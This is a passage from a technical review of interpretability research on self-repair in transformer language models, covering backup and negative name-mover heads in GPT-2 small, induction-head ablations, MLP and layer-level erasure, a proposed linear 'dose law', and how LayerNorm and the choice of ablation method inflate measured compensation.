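For every head, they looked at the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

Kissane and colleagues tested one head by ablation, head 10.2, which happens to be a backup. Its features suggested that it does two unrelated jobs, copying digits (such as the number of an image mentioned earlier) and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

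This is the best support for Arora's suggestion, because it shows a backup head doing measurable work unrelated to names. It may also explain why the head attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John" on IOI and raises the logits of both. A head that copies various things from earlier in the text would do roughly that.

The researchers' notes give themes for four more of the eight backups:

| Backup head | Main themes of its features |
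|---|---|
| 9.0 | abstract concepts, such as actions involving the eyes |
| 10.1 | physical and spatial properties |
| 10.2 | copying digits; ends of web addresses |
| 10.6 | official titles |
| 10.10 | completions with capital letters |

In the same notes, the name mover 9.9 mostly copies names. We would expect this contrast from Arora's suggestion, although official titles and capital letters are fairly close to names.

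If about 90% of all heads have several jobs, almost any head would turn out to have another job, whether or not it was a backup. Arora's explanation requires backup heads to have other jobs, but finding those jobs therefore does little to confirm it.

The method is also weakest in the last three layers, which matter most here. When Kissane and colleagues replaced these layers' outputs with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the model's predictions on IOI changed considerably. They suspect that these layers contain many features for individual names, which are too rare for an autoencoder to learn well. A backup head could therefore do a lot of name moving even if none of its top ten features show it.

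Backup heads attend to the right name even in the intact model, which is some evidence that their usual job involves names. But Gong and colleagues found that, across heads, this attention correlates only weakly (0.09) with how much a head's effect grows after the name movers are removed. Attending to the name seems to make a head a candidate for compensating without determining how much it compensates.

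### Induction heads as a counterexample

If heads generally do whatever work earlier heads leave undone, most tasks should have backups. But Rushing and Nanda's impression is that models don't repair the loss of induction heads or of previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. They suggest that some tasks are so basic that a model has dedicated heads for them, and that others, such as the work of the S-inhibition heads, are too complex for several heads to repeat in different layers. These explanations make the hypothesis harder to test, because one can call any task without backups too basic or too complex.

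A more recent experiment seems to contradict their impression. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026), not the Kevin Wang of the IOI study, measured induction in six models. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, so it measures how much the model benefits from copying.

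Wang mean-ablated the five heads in each model that attended most strongly in the induction pattern. He also ablated a larger community, a group of heads whose weights suggest that they communicate closely and which contains most of the five. The table shows the share of the induction gain that each ablation removed:

| Model | Heads in model | Five top heads | Community without them | Whole community |
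|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

Figures above 100% mean the model did worse on the second block than on the first. The highest figure for the five top heads, 63.7%, comes from GPT-Neo. In that model, removing random groups as large as the community also destroyed most of the gain. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat, not as evidence.

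Removing the top five heads did not abolish induction in any model, and in GPT-2 large it removed only 3.6% of the gain. Wang describes this as compensation, but the experiment measured only the total effect on the loss. The same result could occur if many heads contributed to induction and none of them changed when the top five were removed.

Suppose 20 induction heads each add 1 to the right token's logit, and the loss is ln(1 + e<sup>12−m</sup>), where m is the total they add. Without any of the heads, the loss is 12, close to GPT-2's loss on the first block.

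| Heads removed | Total added (m) | Loss | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.13 | 18% |
| 20 | 0 | 12.00 | 100% |

Removing a quarter of the heads barely reduces performance, because the right token remains far ahead of the others. Removing half reduces it by 18%, and removing both halves reduces it by 100%, yet each remaining head's output is unchanged throughout. A small loss after ablation, or a joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses, therefore doesn't prove that backup heads exist.

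The results for previous-token heads can be explained in the same two ways. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that ablating the previous-token head 4.11 alone removed 1.9% of the gain, ablating 24 other heads in the community removed 13.5%, and ablating all 25 removed 72.9%. Either some of the 24 respond when 4.11 is missing, or they always supply similar information and the induction heads need only one source of it.

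Wang's results do not strictly contradict Rushing and Nanda's either, because Rushing and Nanda measured something different, the repair of direct effects on the logits. Previous-token heads mostly work by supplying information to induction heads, so a model could make up for their loss without this showing in that measure. To find out whether induction heads have backups, researchers would have to ablate the top five heads and measure whether the direct effects of the remaining induction heads grow.

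Even heads that share a task may not be duplicates. Kissane and colleagues found that the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small specialise. Head 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while 5.1 mostly responds only when at least two tokens in a row match. The researchers took real text with longer matches and replaced the second-to-last matching token, leaving a match of only one token. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still averaged 0.43. Nearly every match in Wang's prompts is long, so the two heads would look interchangeable there.

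The six models give mixed evidence about dropout. The five top heads matter about equally in GPT-2 small, which was probably trained with dropout, and Pythia-160M, which probably was not. But GPT-2 medium and large lose under 5% of the gain, compared with 41.3% for the larger Pythia-2.8B. If OpenAI also trained the larger GPT-2 models with dropout, this difference would fit the idea that dropout encourages heads to share work. The two families also differ in training data and design, so the comparison cannot show whether dropout is responsible.

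### Checking the view head by head

If backup heads exist because of their other jobs, ablating any one of them in the intact model should raise the loss on some kind of ordinary text. They should also be able to form without dropout, which fits the compensation in GPT-Neo and Chinchilla. Dropout could still make them more common, for example by leading heads to take on overlapping jobs.

No one appears to have tested the first prediction on all eight known backups. Kissane and colleagues ablated head 10.2 on two other tasks, but their notes on the rest rely only on features. Rushing and Nanda observed backups moving names but did not publish results for individual heads.

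A fairly simple test would be to collect the passages of ordinary text where each backup has the largest direct effect, then ablate it there and measure the loss. Researchers could also record how active the usual name movers are in those passages. If a backup moves names mainly where the name movers are weak, that would support iterative inference. If it mostly does something unrelated, that would support Arora's suggestion. If it has no effect anywhere until the name movers are removed, the dropout hypothesis would explain it better than either explanation.

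The test depends on single heads having jobs of their own, which may not be the case. Arora also suggested that in models with many layers, computations may be spread across heads so that no single head is easy to interpret, much as single neurons can be hard to interpret in large models. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their inspection misses behaviour that depends on several heads together. A backup head with no clear role of its own might therefore be part of a group that has one, and researchers would have to ablate the group to find that role.

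## The view that removal releases opposition already present

A model can compensate for a lost component without any other component taking over its work. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with an example. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later component reads that output and subtracts 0.7 in response, so together they add 0.3. If researchers ablate the early component, the later one stops subtracting. The logit falls by only 0.3, although the early component's direct effect was 1.0, so self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7.

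A backup could produce the same self-repair:

| | Early component | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition, intact | +1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Opposition, early component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup, early component ablated | 0 | +0.7 | 0.7 |

The logit falls by 0.3 under both explanations. If a backup head takes over, the model keeps most of the removed head's contribution to the logit, whereas if another head was already opposing the removed one, their net contribution was only 0.3 and the model loses all of it.

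McGrath and colleagues call the first pattern erasure. In their toy model, a later part either cancels the earlier signal completely or supplies the right value whenever the earlier part fails. In both cases, ablating the earlier part leaves the output unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda count an effect as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drives both, the later one keeps subtracting as before when the earlier one is ablated. They call the release of erasure after an ablation "anti-erasure."

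### Copy suppression

The best-studied case is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that in ordinary text it mainly performs copy suppression, lowering the logit of a token that the model already predicts and that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

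They checked both steps in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a prediction of a token draws more of the head's attention to that token than to any other. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Parts of the same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so this last figure is less distinctive than it seems.

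In the IOI sentence, the predicted name is "Mary", so head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-mover output that the negative heads receive with name-mover output from sentences containing three different names. Both negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". The negative heads' preference for "Mary" therefore comes from the name movers and disappears when researchers ablate them.

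The 39% of self-repair that McDougall and colleagues attribute to the two negative heads is the sum of their shares under this formula, where x<sub>c</sub> and y<sub>c</sub> are head c's contributions to the logit difference before and after the ablation:

share of head c = (y<sub>c</sub> − x<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>)

The sum runs over later heads only, so it leaves out MLP layers and normalisation.

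The other 61% comes from backup heads. The copied name makes these heads attend to "Mary" less, whereas it makes negative heads attend to "Mary" more, so removing the name movers helps the right answer through both kinds of head.

The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different parts of the name movers' output. One part points in the direction that directly raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed only that part from what the later heads read, most backup heads hardly changed. The same part explains some but not all of the negative heads' response. Copy suppression therefore accounts for the negative heads fairly well, but it does not explain what the backup heads detect.

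The negative heads also interact. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more.

### Erasure by MLP neurons

McGrath and colleagues observed erasure only in whole MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible, the individual units whose outputs add up to an MLP layer's output.

They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and picked the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron that repaired the most. On many of these tokens, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole almost always raised it. Selecting neurons this way probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because picking the neuron whose contribution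 rose most favours neurons that started low.

A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied with the text. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to repair for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after an ablation, in ways that largely cancel out.

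The neurons that hold back predictions are already active in the intact model, so they can contribute to self-repair even if training never prepared the model for an ablation. But Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single explanation covers all self-repair, because it varies so much between tokens.

### Layers that correct the layer before

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition between whole layers. They compared the directions of the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. Over about 100,000 tokens, each layer's output tended to oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

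The effect is large for vectors with 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity of two random, independent vectors of this size would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real layers have favoured directions, so the researchers also compared outputs drawn independently from each layer's actual range. A typical case of correction was still about three standard deviations from the value expected from that comparison.

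Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the later layer responds to the earlier one by scaling the earlier layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the output entirely, some layers not only stopped opposing it but wrote in the direction of the missing output. A layer that appears to oppose an earlier layer's output can therefore look like a backup once that output is removed.

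The correction is selective. In a linear approximation, the later layer reversed some parts of the earlier output almost completely and reinforced others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer outputs several candidate features and the next layer, which has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones.

However, adjacent-layer correction cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads, because it was absent from GPT-2. It was also absent from Microsoft's Phi models, but appeared in the other five model families. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to architecture, noting that Phi-3, like GPT-2, has dropout after its attention and MLP layers. If dropout is the reason, it reduces this kind of opposition. But the seven families differ in many other ways, so the absence may have another cause.

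### The dose law

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that in all such responses, later components respond in proportion to a signal, and an ablation only changes the signal's strength. An ordinary ablation cannot test whether the response is proportional because it compares only two states, and a straight line fits any two points. The paper therefore varies the signal's strength in steps.

The method uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers. In the main experiments, the model has to judge a statement as true or false, and the two statements in a pair differ in a single fact. The researchers first identify a core, meaning one or two neurons that carry much of the signal for the answer. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. With m as the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a, the researchers set the activation to

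a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it is at the midpoint and favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has its value from the partner prompt. If the two activations are 6 and 2, for example, then m = 4 and Δ = −4, so a dose of 0.5 sets the neuron to 5.

At each dose, the researchers measure a later component's contribution, E. They replace the component's activation with its activation on the partner prompt, where the core has the same dose. E is the amount by which the margin for the right answer then falls, so it is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Unlike a direct effect, E includes effects that the component has through those after it.

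The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly it responds to that signal. The paper calls a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. For instance, neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma 2 has own = −0.33 on true statements and γ = −0.73. It therefore contributes −1.06 at λ = 1, −0.33 at λ = 0 and +0.40 at λ = −1.

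A component that steps in only when the signal is lost would behave more like a switch. It would stay at its usual value until the signal fell below some level, and only then change. Invented figures show the difference:

| Dose λ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Switch | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The two agree at both ends, so only the doses in between can tell them apart.

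A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer. With own = 0.3 and γ = −0.2, a head contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.3 once the signal is gone, so it supports the answer in both cases. This head is a backup head by the usual definition and a counterweight by the paper's, so the disagreement is narrower than the names suggest. The law implies that a backup head responds gradually and that the connection behind its response is already active in the intact model, but it allows the head to support the answer there too.

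### Results in four larger models

The main experiments used instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. In each model, the core of one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the true-or-false answer.

The researchers chose the later components from the models' weights alone, before running any doses. They looked for directions, such as the output of a single neuron, that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. Of the 81 such directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers note that this ratio depends on how they selected the directions, so it does not show that counterweights are three times as common in general.

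The researchers also tested whether the response is a straight line, since a nonzero slope doesn't show that. They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was at most 9% of the range of a direction's contribution, and in each family the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance.

The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, after allowing for measurement noise, and a curve with a quadratic term did better still. Beyond λ = −1 the responses level off and the linear law fails. The results are evidence against a sharp switch and for a gradual, only approximately linear response.

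### The test on IOI

The test on GPT-2 small bears more directly on backup heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* used 300 pairs of IOI sentences with the two names exchanged. The core was the pair of name movers in layer 9, heads 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads from the published circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to the core. To count as following the law, a head needed a slope reliably different from zero and a response without too much curvature. Seven of the ten passed, all with negative slopes:

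| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Slope γ | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | yes |
| 11.6 | labelled backup, not on the original list | −0.058 | 0.005 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | no |
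| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | no |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | no |

The paper attributes the labels to Wang and colleagues, but head 11.6 is not among their eight backups. The label may still fit what the head does, because Gong and colleagues included 11.6 in the second reference list they built from the intact model.

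Reducing the dose from 1 to 0 raises a head's contribution by the size of its slope. The increase is 0.886 for 10.7, a negative head. For the five heads labelled as backups that passed, the increases add up to about 0.31, or 0.25 without 11.6. By this measure, 10.7 alone responds about three times as strongly as those five heads combined.

The sum is only a rough guide. The researchers measured each head separately, with all the others free to react, and contributions measured this way may not add up to the combined effect. Part of what 10.7 contributes passes through 11.10, for example, so adding the two heads could count the same effect twice. The figures are also on a different scale from direct effects. Replacing a head's output with its output on the partner sentence removes its support for "Mary" and adds about as much for "John", which roughly doubles the change in the margin.

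A head can have a negative slope without opposing "Mary". Head 10.0, a name mover, raises the logit of "Mary" in the intact model, but its slope is negative because it raises "Mary" more when the two earlier name movers contribute less. The backup head 10.10 behaves the same way. Head 11.2, which mainly raises "John", is closer to a true opponent.

The weights offer some independent support. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated strongly (0.82) with how well the name movers' output aligns with each head's query weights, which help determine where the head attends. It had no clear correlation with alignment to the weights that determine what the head copies. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers change where later heads attend.

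### The heads that do not fit

The most serious problem for the paper's account is that backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 had no measurable slope. They are among the clearest candidates for backup name movers, and the direct contribution of 10.6 tripled in Gong and colleagues' knockout experiment. In both experiments, 10.6 could respond only to 9.6 and 9.9, so the difference in results must come from what replaced those two heads' outputs or from how the papers measure a contribution.

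One possible explanation is that λ = 0 replaces the name movers' output with an average of their outputs on the two sentences, rather than removing it. The average still contains about half of each name. This change would affect a head that responds to which name the model has copied, but might not affect one that responds to whether the model has copied any name. The second kind of head would also fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that most backup heads barely respond to the part of the output that directly raises "Mary". The IOI test would then miss a kind of compensation that full removal reveals.

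The response of the third exception, 11.10, first fell and then rose as the dose changed. The researchers suspected that 11.10 receives much of the core's signal through 10.7, so they added 10.7 to the core and set its dose too. The response of 11.10 then became nearly straight, with a slope of −0.27. They proposed this explanation after seeing the curve, but McDougall and colleagues had already found that 10.7 affects how much 11.10 suppresses.

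The number of heads that pass also depends on the analysis. With the reference values the paper uses for the larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes, although the lines predicted the intermediate doses less well. When the researchers left out the measurements at λ = 1, two of the ten no longer passed, but head 8.10 did pass, even though it comes before the core and can't respond to it. As in the larger models, the extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the responses are smooth but not that they are exactly linear.

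The test also covers only ten heads on one task, and it leaves out the two backup heads in layer 9. It is strong evidence that head 10.7 acts as a counterweight, but much weaker evidence that backup heads in general do.

### Does the freezing test contradict this view?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes self-repair as the passive release of a connection that was already there. Gong and colleagues' freezing test might seem to contradict this. After they removed the name movers, holding the eight known backups at their intact outputs eliminated another 0.57 of the margin.

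The two results are compatible, because freezing blocks a release of opposition just as it blocks a takeover. In the example with 1.0 and −0.7, if researchers remove the early component and freeze the later one at −0.7, the total is −0.7 instead of 0. Freezing therefore lowers the total by 0.7, even though the later component only opposed the answer. A loss from freezing shows that a response matters, but not whether the response is gradual or whether the component supported or opposed the answer beforehand.

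Gong and colleagues' experiment with partial removal provides better evidence on both points. At each step, they also measured how much margin the model lost, on average, when they ablated one of the known backups:

| Share of name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin lost by ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

Each step adds about 0.014, so the response is almost exactly linear, as the dose law predicts. But the first figure is already positive, so the backups on average support the right answer in the intact model. The evidence supports a standing, gradual connection for the backup heads, but not the stronger claim that they opposed the answer until the name movers were removed.

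Released opposition also can't keep the right answer ahead by itself. As the first table shows, a component that only stops subtracting ends up contributing zero, so something else must still put "Mary" ahead. In Gong and colleagues' knockout, the eight known backups directly supplied about three quarters of the remaining margin.

Another of their results does support the importance of head 10.7. They chose eight heads by how much each head's direct contribution rose after the removal, and freezing this set caused a loss of 1.62, nearly three times the loss from freezing the known backups. The set repeatedly included 10.7, but one cannot tell from this figure how much of the loss was due to that head.

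### Why training would produce such connections

A standing connection explains how a head responds when a signal weakens, but not why training gave the head a negative slope. In their work on copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues similarly note that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it reduces the loss in the finished model.

"Copy Suppression" gives three speculative reasons why negative heads might form, none of which involves dropout. The heads may limit overconfidence, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They may correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. Or they may offset GPT-2's tendency to predict that the current token will occur again, which is a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

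For backup heads, though, dropout remains a possible cause. In the earlier toy model with two heads in different layers, dropout favoured a later head that writes less when the earlier head's signal is present. Such a head has a negative slope in the intact model. The dropout hypothesis therefore predicts the kind of connection that the dose experiments found, so their results are not evidence against it.

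Dropout is a less natural explanation for opposition. Suppose a model needs to add 0.3 to a logit, and dropout removes each component's output with probability 0.1 and scales it up otherwise. If one component writes 0.3, the variance of the result is 0.111 × 0.3² = 0.010. If an early component writes 1.0 and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever it receives, the average is still 0.3, but the variance is 0.070. Dropout should therefore discourage opposition, which makes the output seven times as variable here, unless opposition has some other benefit. This toy calculation is not from any of the papers, and it resembles GPT-2's training only loosely because it assumes that dropout removes whole outputs.

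Evidence from real models is mixed. GPT-2 and Phi show no adjacent-layer correction, as the calculation would suggest. But McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which they say were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2 small. The Pythia models also have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, which could explain the difference instead. Opposition can also develop without dropout, as it did in the late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B.

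McDougall and colleagues propose using saved training checkpoints to check whether negative heads form at the same time as other heads begin to copy. Measuring slopes in the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues trained at three dropout rates would test whether dropout strengthens or weakens these connections.

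## How much of the compensation comes from the ablation itself

An ablation removes the information a head supplies, but it can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Some of the apparent compensation may be a side effect of that state, in which case dropout isn't needed to explain it. Rushing and Nanda traced one such side effect to LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the logits.

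### How normalisation restores a logit

LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the residual stream vector, then divides the centered vector by a scale proportional to its length. If removing a head shortens the centered vector, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLPs in parallel, because no head or MLP comes after it. Let r be the final stream, L the direction that raises the right token's logit, and ΔH the change in the head's output. Leaving out constants, the logits before and after the ablation are

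logit = (r · L) / S

logit′ = ((r + ΔH) · L) / S′

where S′ is the new scale. The change in the head's direct effect uses the old scale, so ΔDE = (ΔH · L) / S. Substituting this and subtracting the first line from the second gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so normalisation alone produces

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

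The second bracket is the logit that remains without the head. Normalisation enlarges this remainder, whatever it consists of, without any other component taking over the missing head's function.

A small change in scale can offset much of a head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 12 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Ablating the head removes the 0.5 and reduces the scale from 10.2 to 10, which increases the remaining 11.5 by a factor of 1.02, to 11.73. The logit therefore falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale makes up for 46% of the head's direct effect.

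With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by about 0.08, and removing a helpful head would seem to improve the model. Rushing and Nanda found cases of this when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

Normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which widens the gaps between them and so changes the probabilities. The gap between two tokens grows by (S/S′ − 1) times the gap that remains, so an S/S′ of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits.

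### Why the stream gets shorter

Components that favour the same prediction tend to write in similar directions, so a head's output usually makes the residual stream longer. This is especially likely on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, because other components probably favour the same prediction there. Ablation replaces the head's output with one that is less likely to align with the rest of the stream, so the replacement restores little of the lost length.

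Any replacement for the head's output other than zero has some length. In this invented example, the rest of the stream has length 10, and the head's output has length 2 and points partly in the same direction. The replacements are perpendicular to the rest of the stream. The average output is shorter than a single output because outputs in different directions partly cancel.

| Output of the head | Length of the output | Length of the stream | S/S′ |
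|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10.77 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 10.00 | 1.077 |
| Average | 1 | 10.05 | 1.072 |
| Output on another input | 2 | 10.20 | 1.056 |

Rushing and Nanda measured the real ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens where this head had its largest direct effect, the scale shrank on 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

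The type of ablation matters more for some heads than others. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of head 11.3 changed the scale much more than the other two types did, but all three had similar effects for another head in the same layer.

### What the 30% figure means

To see how much normalisation contributes in general, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. Across many layers of several models, normalisation made up for around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect on average.

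They treat this as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise estimate. On many tokens, normalisation repaired more than the head's whole direct effect, and simple averages of the ratio gave extreme values. So they used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

The limits can bias the average upwards. If normalisation restored 50% of the direct effect on half the tokens and took away another 50% on the rest, the true average would be zero, but the average with the limits applied would be 25%. Rushing and Nanda also point out that the 30% could partly mean that normalisation outweighs the head's direct effect on about 30% of tokens.

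The figure is a share of the direct effect, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of the self-repair. The two shares can differ a lot. If a model repairs 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation accounts for 30 of those percentage points, normalisation supplies half of the repair.

### A much smaller figure from 2026

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses checked. The researchers took one strongly responding neuron from each of three models (a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen) and measured the final scale on 50 pairs of true and false statements.

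If only the scale changed, each neuron's contribution would be multiplied by S/S′, which could change its size but not its sign. On false statements, neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma 2 normally contributes −0.715 to the right answer. The researchers gave the core neurons, which carry much of the signal for the answer, their values from the partner statement, and S/S′ rose to 1.08. Normalisation alone would have changed neuron 7088's contribution to about −0.77, but it became +0.615.

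The 4.5% comes from a Qwen neuron under an intervention far stronger than a full exchange of values. With a full exchange, normalisation explained at most 0.6% of any response. In half of the 12 tabulated cases, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

These results don't contradict the 30%, because the two papers measured different things:

| | Rushing and Nanda | *Every Ablation Is a Dose* |
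|---|---|---|
| Intervention | output on unrelated text | value moved towards, or past, that on a partner statement |
| Effect measured | on the whole logit | on one later neuron's contribution |
| Compared with | ablated head's direct effect | change in that neuron's contribution |
| Normalisation's share | around 30% | at most 4.5% |

The difference between a whole logit and one neuron probably matters most. In the earlier example, a 2% change in scale added 0.24 to a logit of 12. The same change would add only 0.002 to a neuron's contribution of 0.1. Normalisation can therefore add a lot to the total while hardly affecting any single component.

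The interventions also affect the stream's length differently. Exchanging values replaces one signal with an opposite one, so it need not shorten the stream. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, stronger interventions lengthened the stream, which weakened every remaining contribution. The researchers say their result does not carry over to ablations that delete a signal, and they recommend holding the scale fixed in such experiments.

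### Normalisation in the name mover knockout

Research on backup heads uses deletion, so we can't use the low figure of 4.5% to determine how much normalisation contributes there. But the formula shows that the final normalisation cannot restore the right answer by itself. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers would have left a logit difference of about 0.05 if nothing else had changed. The normalisation scale would have had to fall to about 2% of its normal value to produce the 2.29 they observed.

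Normalisation can still amplify the contributions of heads that respond. A hypothetical 10% fall in the scale would account for about 0.23 of the final 2.29, or a tenth of the self-repair. This example shows why normalisation affects a logit difference less than a single large logit. The name mover knockout leaves very little of the logit difference between the names for normalisation to enlarge.

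Besides the final LayerNorm, the model has one before every attention layer, and a smaller scale there makes a later head's queries longer. Longer queries produce larger differences between attention scores, so a head that already favours "Mary" could attend to it more strongly without detecting anything about the missing name movers.

Gong and colleagues' test with fixed scales covers both effects, because they fixed every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small. When they did this without ablating anything, the logits stayed within 0.001 of the originals. With the name movers ablated, the average conditional co-ablation score fell in both groups of heads, by about 19% for the backups:

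| Average growth in effect | Scales free | Scales fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 known backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

Normalisation had raised the scores of both groups. Without it, ablating an ordinary head does less damage after the name movers are removed than before, so the known backups stand out more clearly. Fixing both the mean that LayerNorm subtracts and the scale gave almost the same ranking as fixing the scale alone, with a ROC-AUC of 0.978 instead of 0.983.

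The lost 19% probably overstates the effect on the logits. The score is based on squared changes in logits, so a small change in scale has about twice the percentage effect on the score that it has on the logits.

Fixing the scale also creates an unusual state. LayerNorm normally gives later layers vectors with a constant spread, but applying the old scale to a shorter stream makes those vectors too small. The contribution of normalisation is therefore somewhat uncertain, but it would have to be far larger than this test's estimate to explain the backup heads.

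### Ablation types are not interchangeable

The choice of ablation matters for more than normalisation. In an online discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a contributor to that work summarised its point as "the ablation determines the task". For example, replacing a name mover's output with zeros tests how the model performs without that output, while replacing it with the output from a sentence with the names swapped tests how much depends on which name the head copied.

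Mean ablation, described in the same discussion as an approximation of resample ablation, can match it on average and still have a very different effect on a single prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* considers resample ablation with replacements drawn from a balanced set of true and false statements. A replacement from a statement with the same answer changes almost nothing, while one from a statement with the opposite answer reverses the signal. The average effect lies between these two, where almost no single draw falls. Some of the irregularity in measured self-repair may therefore come from the replacements rather than the model's response.

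Mean ablation has a similar problem when two sentences produce nearly the same activation. Suppose the average activation is 5. If two sentences have activations of 6 and 2, the average lies between them. But if they have activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the average lies well outside that range, and mean ablation changes each activation more than swapping the two values would.

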